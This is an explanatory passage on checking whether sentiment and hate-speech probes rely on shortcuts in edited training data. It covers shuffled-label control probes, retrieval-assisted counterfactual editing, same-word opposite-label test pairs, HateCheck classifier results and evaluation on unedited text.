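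A control can still work if its labels preserve the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into another run. Success depends partly on an activation's position in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

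The same method works for the sexism training data, where a probe can reach 75% accuracy from edit status alone. If the researcher shuffles the labels separately within the originals and the revisions, a control probe can still reach that score. A real probe with 90% accuracy then beats its control by only 15 points, compared with 40 points over guessing.

When data is edited in both directions, whether a text was edited predicts almost nothing about its label, so the control should preserve the relationship between words and labels. The researcher can group texts by their score from a lexical baseline and shuffle the labels within each group. If a probe trained on the real labels barely outperforms one trained on the shuffled labels, it is using little information beyond the words. But if the editors used polarity words very consistently, nearly every text in a group has the same label,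 and shuffling changes very few labels.

### Giving editors other people's sentences

Researchers can also try to change what editors write. For *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) trained a search model to find sentences that could help reverse a text's label. They had people edit 200 examples from MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, with or without three retrieved sentences. When the hypothesis was that someone rarely calls, an editor without retrieved sentences wrote "You always call", while one who had them wrote "You run up a big bill on your phone calling me!".

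| Editors | Overlap with the original (self-BLEU) | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Without retrieved sentences | 0.313 | 0.484 |
| With retrieved sentences | 0.092 | 0.765 |

Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences an edited text shares with its original, and edit distance measures how much the editor inserted, deleted or replaced. The editors who had retrieved sentences made much larger and more varied changes. Dixit and colleagues say that these editors relied less on negation and antonyms, but they give only examples, not counts.

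The crowd workers who first received the retrieved sentences did poor work, so the researchers recruited computer science graduate students to edit with the sentences and had crowd workers edit without them. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from who did the editing. The researchers also told both groups not to rely on negations or antonyms, so the experiment doesn't compare retrieval with ordinary instructions.

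Dixit and colleagues also had GPT-3 edit film reviews using words from retrieved sentences. They then applied the significance test for single words to the original reviews combined with either human or GPT-3 revisions.

| Word | z with human revisions | z with GPT-3 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| great | 19.41 | 11.15 |
| best | 11.54 | 8.04 |
| bad | 16.93 | 10.49 |
| terrible | 15.44 | 10.55 |

The four familiar words predict the label less strongly after GPT-3's edits, but their z-scores are all still far above the usual threshold of about 5. The method also has its own artifacts, and "unfortunately" became the strongest sign of a negative review, with a z of 12.27. Some of the improvement may be spurious, since 41% of the GPT-3 revisions in a sample of 100 had the wrong label. For example, a review labeled positive that still calls the film terrible lowers the z of "terrible" without making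 the edits more varied.

Larger edits also keep less of the content constant. When two texts share only a few words, subtracting their activations leaves differences in content as well as sentiment. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the random differences but not the systematic ones. If the spread of the random differences doubles, the researcher needs four times as many pairs for the same precision.

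In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) accept this drawback to get more natural text. Their method keeps words for the main concepts in a review, such as "film" and "source material", and uses a version of GPT-2 trained on text with the opposite sentiment to write a new sentence around them. In one case, it turned a complaint about a film of *Wuthering Heights* into praise and added a mention of Jean Renoir. Such a pair is less suitable for isolating sentiment inside a model, even if both sentences are useful for training a classifier.

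### The same words under opposite labels

A researcher can write pairs of sentences that contain exactly the same words but have opposite sentiment. "I expected a terrible film and got a great one" is favourable, while "I expected a great film and got a terrible one" is not. A classifier that adds up word weights gives both sentences the same score, so it gets exactly one right in every pair. A probe that does much better than 50% must use the order or context of the words.

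The model may still use a crude rule. In both sentences the last polarity word matches the overall sentiment, so the test also needs pairs such as "I got a great film where I expected a terrible one" and its reverse, where the first polarity word matches it. Writing a varied set takes skill, and the sentences may sound contrived. Gardner and colleagues recommend recording the type of each edit in advance so that researchers can see where a model fails. On questions about which of two events happened first, their model got 66.5% right when the edit changed the order in which the text mentions the events, and 60.0% when it changed a word such as "before" or "after".

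*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests hate speech classifiers on similar wording with opposite labels. The researchers reviewed earlier work and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They listed 59 abilities that a classifier might need and kept 29 that they could test with clear labels. Eighteen of the tests contain different expressions of hate. In the other eleven, each harmless case is a minimal change to a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". The researchers made most cases by filling templates with the names of seven groups. Five annotators checked each case, and the researchers discarded those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates.

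The table gives the percentage of cases that three classifiers got right in 2020. The researchers trained two BERT models on different collections of tweets and tested Perspective using its score for attacks on identity.

| Type of case | Label | BERT, about 25,000 tweets | BERT, about 100,000 tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion about a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
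| Positive statement about a group | Harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Negated positive statement | Hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 |
| Negated hateful statement | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Criticism that quotes hate | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |

All three classifiers got most hateful cases right but failed on nearly all negated hateful statements, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". A toxicity probe with this pattern probably responds to alarming words and group names. Overall accuracy would hide much of the problem, because 68.8% of the cases are hateful and a classifier that labels everything hateful would score 68.8%. Both BERT models scored lower, at 63.2% and 60.2%.

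Researchers can also use the templates to test identity terms directly, by changing only the group. The BERT model trained on the smaller collection got 34.9% of the template cases right for women and at least 69% for every other group. A probe whose score changes this much with the name of the group is measuring something besides hostility.

HateCheck has its own artifacts because a small team wrote its test cases, which average about nine words. A classifier that passes may still fail on real posts, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, though passing does rule out particular weaknesses. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the design to ten languages. Testing a probe trained on English pairs in these other languages could show whether it depends on English editors' habits, but only if the language model represents those languages well enough for the probe to transfer.

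### Unedited text

A probe can't benefit from recognising edits when it is tested on naturally written text, and the choice of test can change which training data look best. Dixit and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, either on IMDb reviews alone or on those reviews plus 1,700 revisions.

| Training data | Crowd workers' edited pairs | Researchers' contrast set | Tweets | Short film reviews (SST-2) |
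|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 83.8 | 81.4 | 75.3 | 84.6 |
| With human revisions | 88.5 | 86.7 | 75.8 | 88.2 |
| With GPT-3 revisions based on retrieved sentences | 86.4 | 84.6 | 78.1 | 90.8 |

The human revisions helped more on edited reviews, and the GPT-3 revisions helped more on unedited text. Howard and colleagues found a similar pattern with their looser edits.

Tests on natural text can also mislead. A probe may fail on tweets because they differ from film reviews in length and topic, or because its threshold is wrong for them. It may also succeed by using polarity words, which predict sentiment almost everywhere. To make this less likely, the researcher can select natural texts that a lexical baseline gets wrong, since their words point to the wrong label. Many of these texts will express mixed opinions, so several people should label each one, and the researcher should keep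 only the texts they agree on.
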